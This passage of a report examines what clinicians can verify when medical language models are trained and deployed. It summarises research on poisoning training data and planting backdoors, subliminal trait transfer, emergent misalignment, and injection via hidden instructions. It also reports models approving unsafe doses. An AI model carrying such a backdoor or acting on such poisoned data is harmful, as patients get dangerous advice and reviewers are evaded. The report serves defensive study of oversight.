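# Clinician oversight of medical language models: what it can verify in training and in use

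## How medical language models are built and where clinicians review them

A medical language model is a large language model that people use for health questions or clinical work. It produces text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. Some of these models are general chatbots. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions each week. Other models get extra training on medical text, and hospitals use them to draft notes, answer patients' messages or suggest diagnoses.

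A wrong answer from a medical language model can injure someone, so developers and hospitals ask clinicians to review these models. Clinician review means a qualified health professional judges training material or model output, before or after anyone uses it. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Healthcare Stakeholders*, Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that professionals must take part throughout, from curating the training data to guiding the finished model. How much clinicians can see varies widely by stage.

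Suppose an adult writes that they took two Extra Strength Tylenol caplets earlier and asks whether they can take two more. Each caplet contains 500 mg of acetaminophen (paracetamol), and the US label allows two caplets every six hours and no more than six in 24 hours. "Earlier" might mean one hour ago or eight, and the person hasn't said what else they took that day, so a good model should ask about both before answering. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 230 similar questions, most of them from Reddit.

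### From raw text to a released model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large corpus. The correct answer is always the token that comes next in the text, so nobody has to label the data. Developers of medical models often then train the model the same way on medical text, which the survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) calls continued pretraining.

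*MedXIAOHE* (2026), a technical report from ByteDance, describes a medical model that went through continued pretraining on about 640 billion tokens, of which 310 billion came from the public web, 280 billion from licensed books and papers, and the rest from images of lesions and open datasets. Software removed duplicates and applied simple rules. A small classifier then picked out the high-quality passages, and a larger language model checked a sample of its choices. A clinician reading 300 tokens a minute nonstop would need about 4,000 years to read it all. ByteDance hired licensed physicians to label medical images, and a senior panel corrected the labels, but nobody can do that for the text. A fluent forum post with the wrong Tylenol limit may well pass this kind of filtering, because a wrong number does not make a passage look low-quality. After training, the limit exists only as a pattern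 across billions of numerical weights, so a pharmacist cannot look it up.

In the next step, fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on questions with good answers, adjusting its weights so that its own answers come closer to those examples. Doctors mostly don't write the examples. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) describes every step of such a pipeline at the Swiss university EPFL. Four clinicians rewrote the prompts used to generate new exam questions and patient cases with another language model, gpt-oss-120b. The same model wrote the answers. It had eight attempts at each multiple-choice question, and the pipeline dropped the question if none of them matched the answer key. One clinician read 60 items from an earlier version of the corpus and rejected ten, after which the team regenerated truncated answers and tightened the filter. The final corpus has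 533,888 rows.

The four clinicians who edited the prompts probably had more influence than the one who read the items, because a change to a prompt affects every question generated from it, while striking out a bad item removes only that item. For example, they narrowed an instruction against "outdated" treatments because it could backfire in places with few resources.

ByteDance instead had several models answer each question, and sent it to medically trained annotators mainly when the models disagreed or the key conclusions remained uncertain. This reserves the annotators' limited time for hard cases, but if every model gives the same wrong dose limit, an annotator probably won't check it.

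After fine-tuning, many developers use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to raise a score, the reward. Clinicians can supply the reward by ranking pairs of answers: a separate reward model learns to predict their rankings and then scores new answers in their place. Or they can write a rubric, a list of criteria with points. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets out the usual notation. Each question comes with criteria c₁, c₂ and so on, each worth w points, where w may be negative. A judge model, meaning a second language model that does the grading, marks each criterion as met (m = 1) or unmet (m = 0). In the simplest scheme the reward is

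R = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …) / (sum of the positive points)

A rubric for the Tylenol question might give 5 points for asking when the last dose was, 3 for stating the 24-hour limit, and −8 for approving another dose without knowing when the last one was. A reply that states the limit and tells the person to take the dose scores (3 − 8)/8, or about −0.63. A reply that only asks when the last dose was scores 5/8.

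Clinicians can improve training by editing the rubrics used to grade a model's answers. *ClinAlign* (2026) found that training on physician-edited rubrics gave better results than training on the machine-written drafts, with some of the largest gains on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. The paper attributes the improvement to edits that removed ambiguity and fixed badly specified criteria. But a physician who approves a rubric does not see the judge model apply it to every answer in training. Physicians may not read every rubric, either. In ByteDance's system, experts refined a fixed set of criteria, while a model wrote additional ones for each conversation.

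In testing, clinicians see the product for the first time much as patients will. OpenAI works with more than 260 physicians, who have reviewed over 700,000 example responses, and it turns their comments into rubrics. It also asked physicians to write their own replies to health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel compared 3,500 responses from the physicians and the models, and rated GPT-5.5 Instant's higher than the physicians'. This is good evidence about the conversations in the test, but weaker evidence about unusual ones that nobody thought to include.

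The company then releases the model and soon follows it with another. GPT-5.3 Instant came out in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May. After release, there are far too many conversations for any panel to review. OpenAI counts billions of health messages a week, so all the responses its physicians have ever reviewed would be less than 0.1% of one week's total. Automated monitors check the live conversations instead. The share of health responses they flagged for at least one possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months.

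A hospital that buys a model usually cannot retrain it, but its clinicians can often change the instructions sent with each question. Kousar and colleagues tested two such changes. A checklist of details to check, such as the strength, the earlier doses and the time since the last one, made models more cautious but sometimes less accurate. A sheet of drug facts made them more accurate, but it could also lead them to overlook missing information, which is what matters in the Tylenol question. Even a sensible local change to the instructions therefore needs to be tested again.

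For the Tylenol question, a clinician's position at each stage looks roughly like this:

| Stage | What the clinician sees | What stays hidden | What the clinician can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | At most a list of sources and some samples | Nearly all the text, including any wrong dose limits | Which sources go in |
| Fine-tuning | Prompts and a sample of questions with answers | The other answers, and their effect on the weights | Prompts, answer keys, single bad answers |
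| Preferences and rubrics | Pairs of answers, or criteria with their points | Most of the judge model's marks | Rankings, wording, the points for asking about the last dose |
| Testing | Finished answers to the test questions | Answers to everything else, and the cause of an error | The questions, the pass mark, the advice to release or wait |
| Release and updates | Drafts to approve, alerts, or audit samples | Conversations outside the sample, and often what an update altered | The draft in hand, local instructions, error reports |

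### Accuracy, reliability and compliance

Accuracy, reliability and compliance each need a different kind of evidence. An output is accurate if it is medically correct and faithful to the patient's information. A pharmacist who reads the model's reply to the Tylenol question and finds it right has established accuracy in that one case. Reliability requires more, because the model must stay accurate across repeated runs, rewordings, patient groups and model updates. Compliance means that the system and its use meet legal and professional requirements, including those on data.

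Accuracy needs a trustworthy reference answer for every case, and for dosing questions the drug label provides one. Even then a single percentage can mislead. Kousar and colleagues ran eight models and found two with nearly the same accuracy, Qwen2.5-14B at 53.0% and GPT-4o-mini at 54.3%. The first approved 14.0% of the doses that the label forbids. GPT-4o-mini approved 48.2% of them. In one case it accepted 2,000 mg at once, twice a day, because it checked the 4,000 mg daily total and ignored the limit on a single dose. (Most of the eight models are small or old, so the rates say little about the best current systems. The pattern is the useful part.)

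Testing a model's reliability requires asking it the same question more than once. The same study put each question to each model five times. GPT-5.6-terra was the most consistent, with an average of 93.6% of its runs agreeing on the most common answer, but only 54.8% of its final answers were right. Answering "no" to everything would have scored 49.6%. Consistency is therefore necessary for reliability but far from sufficient. Other systems are not even consistent. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) describes a system that reviewed each patient's medicines ten times from identical inputs. Only 27 of 190 patients got highly consistent results. The software that scored the reviews varied about five times less than the system did, so inconsistent scoring probably explains little of the variation. A clinician who saw only one of a patient's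 ten reviews could not have known whether the others agreed with it.

Evidence of compliance is mostly documents: licences, patients' consent, regulatory approvals, and records of who checked what. The licences for many of the clinical guidelines behind the EPFL team's training questions forbid republication, so the team released the questions and a list of sources. It also states that its models are not for clinical use. A pharmacist could not learn about either restriction by reviewing the models' answers, even if every answer were correct.

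### Approving, supervising and auditing

"A clinician reviews the output" can describe very different jobs.

A clinic may require staff to approve every output. For example, the model drafts a reply about the next Tylenol dose, and a nurse reads it before sending it to the patient. Only this arrangement has a person check every output before it reaches the patient. Its weakness is that the nurse's attention can lapse, particularly after two hundred good drafts in a row. Researchers have run trials in physicians to measure automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice against contrary evidence or one's own judgement.

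Under supervision with the power to intervene, the model replies directly while a clinician watches and can step in. One nurse can cover many conversations this way, but mostly sees the ones an alert flags. An alert for any mention of more than 4,000 mg a day would catch some dangerous replies but miss one approving a second 1,000 mg dose after two hours. The nurse also has to step in before the patient acts on the reply.

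Auditing happens after replies are sent. A pharmacist, for example, grades 300 of last month's replies, chosen at random. The audit comes too late for anyone who took a wrong dose, but it can estimate how often the model errs, which the other arrangements do badly. If a nurse rejects 2% of drafts, the approval log looks the same whether the model errs 2% of the time or errs 10% of the time and the nurse misses most of the errors.

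### Measuring the reviewer

Telling those possibilities apart requires knowing reviewer sensitivity, the share of errors that a reviewer catches, and reviewer specificity, the share of error-free outputs that a reviewer passes.

The EPFL audit provides real counts. The reviewer here is a language model (Gemini 3.6 Flash) that screened the same 60 training items as the clinician, and the clinician's verdict serves as the ground truth.

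| | Clinician rejected | Clinician accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen flagged | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| Screen passed | 1 | 33 | 34 |
| Total | 10 | 50 | 60 |

Sensitivity is 9/10, or 90%, and specificity is 33/50, or 66%. The sensitivity estimate is very rough because it rests on only ten rejected items, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98%. The screen was worse at identifying the type of fault. Of the six items in which the clinician found a factual error, the screen marked only three as factually wrong.

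A flag is less useful when errors are rarer. In this sample, 9 of 26 flags were right. If the same screen checked 10,000 answers of which 1% were wrong, it would catch 90 of the 100 errors but also flag about 3,400 of the 9,900 good answers, so fewer than 3 in 100 flags would be right. A reviewer faced with that many false alarms will soon start dismissing flags without checking them, including some that are right, so poor specificity also lowers sensitivity.

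Researchers can measure a clinician's performance with the same table, but the top row is hard to fill in because someone must already know which outputs are wrong. They can plant errors in the queue or have a panel settle each case independently. A hospital that has done neither does not know its reviewers' sensitivity, however experienced they are.

### How many answers to read

Suppose the model approves a dangerous dose in a fraction p of its replies. If the replies are independent, the chance that n random ones contain no such error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of meeting at least one, that number has to fall to 0.05:

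n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. If an error occurs once in 1,000 replies, clinicians therefore need to review about 3,000 random replies to have a 95% chance of finding it.

The rule also works in reverse. If a reviewer reads n random replies and finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. Three hundred replies without an error are therefore compatible with an error rate as high as 1%, which would mean 100 wrong answers a day in a service that answers 10,000 dosing questions daily.

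This assumes that the reviewer catches every error. A reviewer with sensitivity s finds errors at a rate of s × p, so the required sample grows to 3/(s × p), and a sample with no errors found only bounds the error rate at 3/(s × n). At 50% sensitivity, the required sample of 3,000 replies becomes 6,000, and the 1% bound becomes 2%.

A sample of 60 items, the size of the EPFL audit, will very likely include at least one row with a fault that affects 5% of rows. For a fault in one row per 1,000, the chance is only about 6%, although a corpus of 533,888 rows would contain more than 500 such rows. The rule applies only to the population that the reviewer sampled from. Replies that a developer chose as interesting do not count towards n, and strictly, neither do replies from an earlier version of the model.

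## Checking training data that clinicians cannot read

The sampling rule assumes that a clinician can draw a random item from the training data and judge it. Usually the clinician can't, because the data is too large to read, consists of patients' records, is kept secret by the developer, or was written by another model.

### Why clinicians can't simply read it

Size is the most obvious obstacle, as ByteDance's corpus showed. A clinician who reads 330 tokens a minute (roughly 250 English words) would need about 50 million hours to read one trillion tokens, or 25,000 working years of 2,000 hours each. A thousand clinicians would need 25 years, and the model would be obsolete by then.

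Fine-tuning data is much smaller than pretraining data, and clinicians can read it if someone pays them to. *SafeMed-R1* (2026) describes a medical model for which 160 physicians from 14 specialties reviewed 362,130 candidate items in two months and kept 311,088. At least two licensed clinicians approved each item they kept. That is about 3,900 approvals per physician, or about 90 per working day, with around five minutes for each if they did nothing else.

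Privacy also limits what clinicians can check, and this is harder to solve with money. Some clinical models learn from hospital notes. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* names GatorTron and MedBERT, whose developers used de-identified health records. Hospitals can't give such notes to outside clinicians for checking, because removing names does not always stop someone from recognising a patient. If a note records that a patient tolerated penicillin, even a clinician with full access can judge only whether that is plausible, not whether it happened, because without a name they can't ask the patient.

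Commercial secrecy affects even models that look open. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues point out that most medical models are either proprietary or "open-weight", which means that anyone can download the finished model but not its training data. A hospital can test an open-weight model extensively and still not know which dosing tables it was trained on. The EPFL team also released its data and code, but inspectable models currently score lower. The team's best fully open model averages 54.6% on five medical benchmarks, while MedGemma-27B, an open-weight model less than half the size, averages 63.8%.

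Finally, more and more training text has no human author. In the EPFL corpus, gpt-oss-120b wrote roughly 340,000 of the questions as well as the answers. A model that gets a dose wrong may repeat the mistake in thousands of fluent answers, and a suspicious reader has no study to look up. Other models are of limited help in finding these mistakes. In the EPFL audit, the clinician found four hallucinations (invented statements), and the two language models that checked the corpus found only one of them.

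### What a little misinformation does

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, measured what happens when someone deliberately plants false text in this unread data, an attack called data poisoning. To simulate one, they replaced a small share of the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, with fake medical articles that contradicted accepted practice. They trained some models from scratch on the altered text and others on the original text for comparison. Human reviewers then read hundreds of passages in which the models discussed the treatment, risks or diagnosis of particular conditions and drugs.

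(A summary by NYU Langone, the team's own hospital, gives the impression that the researchers corrupted GPT-4 and Llama 2. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* makes clear that they trained their own, much smaller models, with 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters.)

In the first experiments, the fake articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the training text. The team then lowered the share, and the smallest that significantly increased harmful answers was 0.001% of tokens, in the 4-billion-parameter model. That model trained on about 105 billion tokens, so 0.001% is about a million tokens, or 1,700 articles of the length the team used. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful completions rose by 4.8%.

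This rise is modest and occurred in small models that had not been trained to follow instructions, so it is weak evidence of how much harm the same dose would do in a current chatbot. More worryingly, standard tests did not detect the problem. The corrupted models matched the clean ones on the usual benchmarks, including MedQA, which consists of medical board exam questions, and MedMCQA, which draws on Indian entrance exams. One reason may be that models this small already do badly on medical exams, so their scores have little room to fall. But an exam that covers all of medicine also has few questions on any one poisoned topic, and this limitation would apply equally to larger models.

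The team tried three repairs. They told the model to keep to the best evidence, gave it relevant PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuned a more heavily poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these significantly reduced the harm. These failures are weaker evidence than the main result because the tests were small and a model that hasn't learned to follow instructions won't benefit much from being told to be careful.

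### Screening answers with a knowledge graph

The defence that did better checks what the model writes instead of its training data. It uses a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triplets of concept, relation and concept, such as "metformin / may treat / type 2 diabetes". The study's graph has 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets, which software extracted from PubMed papers.

GPT-4 first turns a passage into triplets. A second, smaller model then matches each triplet to the closest concepts and relation in the graph, for example matching "lung cancer" to "lung carcinoma". The claim counts as true if the graph contains the resulting triplet and false if it doesn't. A separate step checks for negations because the matching tends to confuse "does not treat" with "may treat".

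Alber and colleagues report that the screen caught 91.9% of harmful passages, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines recall (another name for sensitivity) with precision, the share of flags that are right. Given F1 and recall, one can solve for precision:

precision = (F1 × recall) / (2 × recall − F1) = (0.857 × 0.919) / (1.838 − 0.857) ≈ 0.80

So about one flag in five was false. That sounds tolerable, but it depends on how many of the test passages were harmful. The supplement also gives the screen's overall accuracy, 78.1%, which is enough to reconstruct the full table. Per 1,000 passages it comes out roughly like this:

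| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen flagged | 656 | 161 | 817 |
| Screen passed | 58 | 125 | 183 |
| Total | 714 | 286 | 1,000 |

More than 70% of the test passages were harmful, and the screen flagged over half of the harmless ones, giving it a specificity of about 44%. If a hospital used it on 10,000 passages of which 1% were harmful, it would catch 92 of the 100 harmful passages but also raise about 5,600 false alarms, too many for any clinician to review carefully.

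A better graph would presumably help, since the screen flags any true claim the graph doesn't contain. The team also tried the UMLS, a US government collection of medical vocabularies that has few usable relations between concepts. Recall rose to 94.5%, but only because the screen treated nearly every claim as false.

The method has other inherent gaps. Triplets don't include numbers, so "acetaminophen may treat pain" counts as true whether the reply recommends two caplets or twenty. They also leave out details about the patient, for whom a generally correct treatment may be dangerous. An omission produces no triplet, so a reply that leaves out the crucial warning passes. A graph built from published papers contains whatever errors those papers share and lacks anything doctors have learned since.

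### How many bad documents it takes

Alber and colleagues measured the dose of bad text as a percentage of the corpus. If the effect depends on that percentage, larger corpora offer some protection, because an attacker has to plant more text to reach the same share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text, and put 100, 250 or 500 bad documents into each corpus. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish only in response to a particular trigger, a type of behaviour called a backdoor.

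The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In fine-tuning, too, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to whether the attack worked.

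The experiment tested backdoors, so it doesn't show that 250 fake articles could corrupt any medical model. A backdoor's trigger can be a phrase that appears nowhere else in the corpus, so no clean text contradicts the bad documents. But thousands of true claims about a vaccine would contradict a false one, so the number of fake articles needed may well grow with the corpus.

Souly and colleagues did not settle whether backdoors planted during pretraining survive later training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that they can, and that the attack worked better in larger models. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a preference for one company over a rival instead of a backdoor. Clean fine-tuning weakened this preference, and weakened it more in larger models.

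Random sampling is impractical for detecting an attack that poisons only a few hundred documents in a large training set. If 250 of 100 million documents are bad, the proportion p is 0.0000025, and by the 3/p rule a reviewer must read about 1.2 million documents for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one. At 1,000 tokens per document, that much reading would take about 30 working years.

The reviewer must then recognise the document as false, and there is a little evidence on how hard that is. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), two PhD candidates in medicine looked for planted texts in a pool of 200. Their average F1 was 0.49 when 20 of the texts were planted and 0.087 when only two were. A reader would score 0.087 by finding one of the two planted texts and wrongly flagging 20 sound ones. Two readers are too few for a firm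 conclusion, and the texts were meant for a library that a model consults, not for training. Still, if reviewers recognised only half of the false documents they read, the 1.2 million documents to review would become 2.4 million.

### Would reading everything be enough?

Expert clinicians with unlimited time and money to read every training item would catch most false statements. They would still miss anything a model can learn from the text that the text does not state.

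In 2025, Cloud and colleagues demonstrated an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When they then ask the student for its favourite animal, it says "cat" much more often than before. A clinician could read all 10,000 lists in the training set and find nothing to object to, because nothing in them is wrong.

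Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. In their experiments it disappeared when they updated all the model's weights instead of using LoRA, a method that uses less computing power by training a small add-on. It also depended on giving the model the same standing instructions in testing as in training. In one case the student model named wolves in 50% of its answers with matching instructions and 13% without any instructions, compared with 9% before training.

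Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did produce the effect while updating all the weights. They also found it, though much weaker, between models with different starting weights, training text and architecture. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97% of students preferred the target animal more strongly than any student in the control group did, and the typical rise was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in starting weights and in the order of their training data, 19% did, and the typical rise was under one point. In some models, much of the preference transferred even when the researchers shuffled the numbers in the training data, preserving only how often each one occurred.

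This matters to medical developers because many of them fine-tune on another model's answers. The EPFL team's approach is probably one of the safer ones, since its teacher, gpt-oss-120b, comes from a different family than any of the models it taught. A developer who uses a model to write training data for its own successor takes a greater risk. But most of these experiments involve favourite animals and small models, so it is not clear whether a preference for one manufacturer's drug would pass from teacher to student in the same way.

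Training a model on wrong medical advice can also do damage that a reader of the individual answers would not predict. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to help write 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, and produced correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to them. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set. The models trained on wrong answers gave bad advice in that field and also gave malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. One model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

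The likely explanation is that the model learned many kinds of character from its pretraining text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that they call a "toxic persona". Increasing this activity made a normal model misbehave, and reducing it made a misaligned model behave better.

A clinician who can recognise subtly wrong answers would need to read only a small sample of the data to have a good chance of finding one. With health advice, the misbehaviour appeared once about 25% of the answers were subtly wrong, and at that rate a clinician who reads eleven random items has a better than 95% chance of seeing a wrong one. The toxic persona pattern became more active at 5%, when the tests of behaviour still showed nothing, and at that rate reading about 60 items would give the same chance. The damage also seems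 fairly easy to undo. When the team took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure computer code and trained it on about 140 correct health answers, only 0.5% of its test answers were still misaligned. The team advises developers to focus on checking the data used near the end of training, which is also the part that clinicians can read.

### What can stand in for reading

A hospital group might train a model on its own de-identified notes and offer it to other hospitals, whose clinicians would never see those notes. The clinicians would have to rely on other evidence, and it makes sense to start with what the developer can document.

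A provenance record shows where each item came from, who changed it and who approved it. For the hospital group's model, it might list the departments, the years and the number of patients in each age group. An outside paediatrician could then see that the notes include hardly any children, or that they all predate a change in treatment guidelines. *SafeMed-R1* describes a record kept for each fine-tuning item, with its scores, the edits and the outcome of any dispute between reviewers. If the model later makes a mistake, its developers can look up which items led to it and who approved them.

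A record of where training data came from cannot establish that the content is correct. Alber and colleagues sorted the Pile's 22 sources by how well they are moderated, and classed seven as vulnerable to planted misinformation, including Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. They classed the PubMed collections as stable, along with Project Gutenberg, on the grounds that nobody can tamper with a book published before 1919. That is a sensible judgement about tampering, but a model should not learn medicine from books that old.

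Developers can next filter the data with software that removes duplicates and garbled text and picks out impossible values in hospital notes, such as a body temperature of 73°C. A developer who filters well can show that certain known problems are absent. But well-written falsehoods, like the forum post with the wrong Tylenol limit, can still get through. Graf and colleagues found that planted web comments passed standard filters about as often as ordinary ones. Filtering doesn't stop subliminal learning either, which occurred in those experiments even though the researchers had removed every mention of the animal. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that compares several datasets for the same task and can keep the trait from showing in the model's answers, but the model still learns it.

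Sampling by risk makes much better use of a clinician's time than sampling at random. Suppose the 250 bad documents all concern one drug, and 20,000 of the 100 million documents mention it. Searching for the drug's name and sampling from the results raises p from 0.0000025 to 0.0125, which cuts the required sample from 1.2 million documents (30 years of reading) to 240 (about twelve hours). Drugs suit this approach because the names of specific medications were among the rarest medical terms that Alber and colleagues counted in the Pile. But it only works if somebody guesses the right drug, since a clean result for warfarin is no evidence about insulin.

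Developers can also estimate which training examples influence the model most, and send those to clinicians first. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tried this with a model they had fine-tuned on bad career advice, which gave misaligned answers 45% of the time. Retraining it without the most influential fifth of the examples lowered the rate to about 40%, while leaving out the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. When they removed the examples that a safety classifier had rated most harmful, the rate hardly changed, so a clinician's sense of which answers look worst might not be a reliable guide either. The most influential examples also differed between models, so a developer would need to redo the ranking for each one. Outsiders can't rank the examples without both the data and the weights.

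Auditors can get access that the public cannot. The hospital group could let outside clinicians work on its own secure computers, under a duty of confidentiality. These clinicians could draw the sample themselves instead of accepting one that the developer picked, and check whether the provenance record is true. They could also search for high-risk drugs and count how often the notes contradict current guidelines. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues argue that a comprehensive audit is impossible without access to both the data and the training process, and this is surely right for questions about what went into a model. But everyone else has to trust the auditors' account of what they found, and the findings go out of date when the group retrains the model on new notes.

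Behavioural tests don't require access to the training data, so testers can run them even when the data are secret or private. The tests can establish how the model answers the test questions, whatever the cause of an error. The choice of questions matters a great deal. In the study by Alber and colleagues, reviewers who read open-ended answers on the poisoned topics found harm that the exam questions had missed, but they knew which topics to ask about. If a model has a backdoor, a tester who doesn't include the trigger will see normal behaviour. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

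Tests can also find problems that don't come from training data. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that for tools that look things up or take actions, a malicious instruction hidden in a web page or clinical note is often a more pressing danger than data poisoning. A hospital considering the group's model can test for this on its own systems. Its clinicians can also check the model's answers against the records of their own patients, since they can find out what happened to them.

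## Collecting clinicians' judgements for training and measuring their agreement

Clinicians can be sure of having read only the training data they produce themselves. Developers usually ask them to write example answers, rank a model's answers or write rubrics. Developers then treat these judgements as correct in training, so it matters a great deal whether a second clinician would have judged the same way.

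### Writing model answers

A clinician's ideal reply to the Tylenol question shows in one example what to ask first, which limit to state and how worried to sound. But fine-tuning on that reply alone can't teach the model that the question about the last dose was essential and the friendly opening optional, and it provides no example of a bad reply to avoid.

Doctors' replies also leave out a surprising amount. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. Hospital physicians wrote answers for 285 of the cases, and other physicians graded them. The average answer met 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. Eleven recent language models met between 39.6% and 52.1% on the full set, even though their grader, GPT-5.1, was stricter than physicians. Brevity probably explains much of the gap, since few doctors would put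 thirty points into one message, but a model that imitated these answers would still learn to leave the same things out.

Developers often have a language model write the answers instead, as the EPFL team did. A pilot experiment in *ClinAlign*, a project led by the Chinese company Ant Group, suggests that this has limits too. GPT-5.1 wrote 9,000 answers to 3,000 HealthBench questions, with the rubrics and a clinician's ideal answer in front of it. A small model fine-tuned on them improved from 41.3% to about 52% on those questions, but showed no lasting improvement on 2,000 others. (A larger model, or answers from doctors, might have done better.)

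### Ranking answers

Picking the better of two answers is quick, and the clinician doesn't have to explain the choice.

Lausanne University Hospital (CHUV) has run one of the larger projects of this kind. Carra's *Keeping humans in the loop* reports 231 experts and 3,394 vignettes, which are short descriptions of realistic cases. CHUV's project page lists slightly more clinicians, 241 from 22 specialties, and more than 12,500 evaluations. The clinicians wrote the vignettes, then used a web platform called MOOVE to compare models' answers and rate them for qualities such as accuracy, safety and fairness. The hospital used the results to train a 70-billion-parameter open model, partly so that it could keep patients' data in-house. It reports that the trained model improved on 11 dimensions, including safety, and performed about as well as leading proprietary systems. Its page does not give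 the size of these gains or how often the clinicians agreed.

A reward model usually turns such choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a clinician prefers A is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the reward model gives replies A and B equal scores, it predicts a 50% chance that a clinician will prefer A. If A scores one point higher, the predicted chance is 73%. Training uses only the gap between the scores, so the model learns that A is better than B without learning whether either is safe. If two replies both approve a dangerous dose of Tylenol, the better written one still gets the higher score.

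*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 choices that clinicians made on MOOVE. In about 5,200 of these comparisons, the same clinician had also scored both answers for safety. The chosen answer scored lower than the rejected one in 4% of them and the same in 42%, so it scored no higher in 46%. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor guide to safety. But when two answers are equally safe, as in the ties, a clinician ought to choose on other grounds. They also found that length, clarity and completeness predicted the choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. They class completeness as a surface feature, which is debatable, because an incomplete answer may lack a crucial warning.

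Elhassan and colleagues' practical advice, to report failure rates separately from preference rankings, holds up better. GPT-OSS-120B ranked first by preference, yet 18.0% of its ratings for harmlessness were failures, against 7.2% for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered different questions, so this is not a fair comparison, but nobody could have learned the 18.0% failure rate from the rankings. Elhassan and colleagues also tried reversing any choice in which the clinician had scored the rejected answer higher on accuracy or harmlessness. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had a language model compare answers on five criteria, including safety. For each criterion, it had to state a preference or call the answers equal, and it was told not to name an overall winner. Clinicians could work the same way, though each comparison would take longer.

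### Writing and editing rubrics

A rubric, unlike a ranking, records the reasons for a judgement, and a judge model can apply it to any number of new answers. However, it captures only what its author thought of, and only as precisely as the author worded it. Deciding how many points each criterion is worth is also a judgement. *ClinConsensus* weights all its criteria equally, so an answer loses as much for missing an emergency as for omitting a courtesy.

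Writing rubrics from scratch is slow. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a physician took 8 to 16 hours to write each case with its reference answer and rubric, and that independent review took another 2 to 4 hours.

In *ClinAlign*, physicians edited rubrics drafted by a language model. The researchers started with 7,034 medical questions from public collections, each with two answers from language models. Three physicians independently chose the better answer. The researchers then gave GPT-5.1 the question, both answers and the majority's choice, and asked it to draft a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. One physician marked criteria that were wrong, unclear or missing, and a second audited the changes. If they disagreed, the rubric went through another round. The physicians settled 75.3% of the rubrics in the first round, 15.4% in the second and the rest in the third.

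The 111 physicians worked 632.2 hours at $24 an hour, for a total of $15,172.80. That is about $2.16 and 5.4 minutes per rubric.

| Task | What it captures | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing answers | A whole reply, with its order and tone | A full reply for every question | Which parts matter, other good replies, whatever the author found too obvious to write |
| Ranking answers | An overall judgement, including things that are hard to put into words | Reading two answers | The reasons, and whether both answers are unsafe |
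| Writing rubrics | Explicit reasons that a judge model can reuse | 8 to 16 hours in *ClinConsensus*, including the case and reference answer | Anything the author didn't think of |
| Editing drafted rubrics | The same, where the physician corrects the draft | About 5.4 minutes in *ClinAlign* | Possibly, whatever the draft left out |

### Does the draft bias the physician?

Trials of automation bias (described in a later section) mostly involve clinicians using a finished model. Physicians who edit model-drafted rubrics could bring the same bias into training. If GPT-5.1 drafts a rubric for the Tylenol question that doesn't reward asking about the last dose, and the physician doesn't notice the omission, the judge model will give full marks to replies that never ask.

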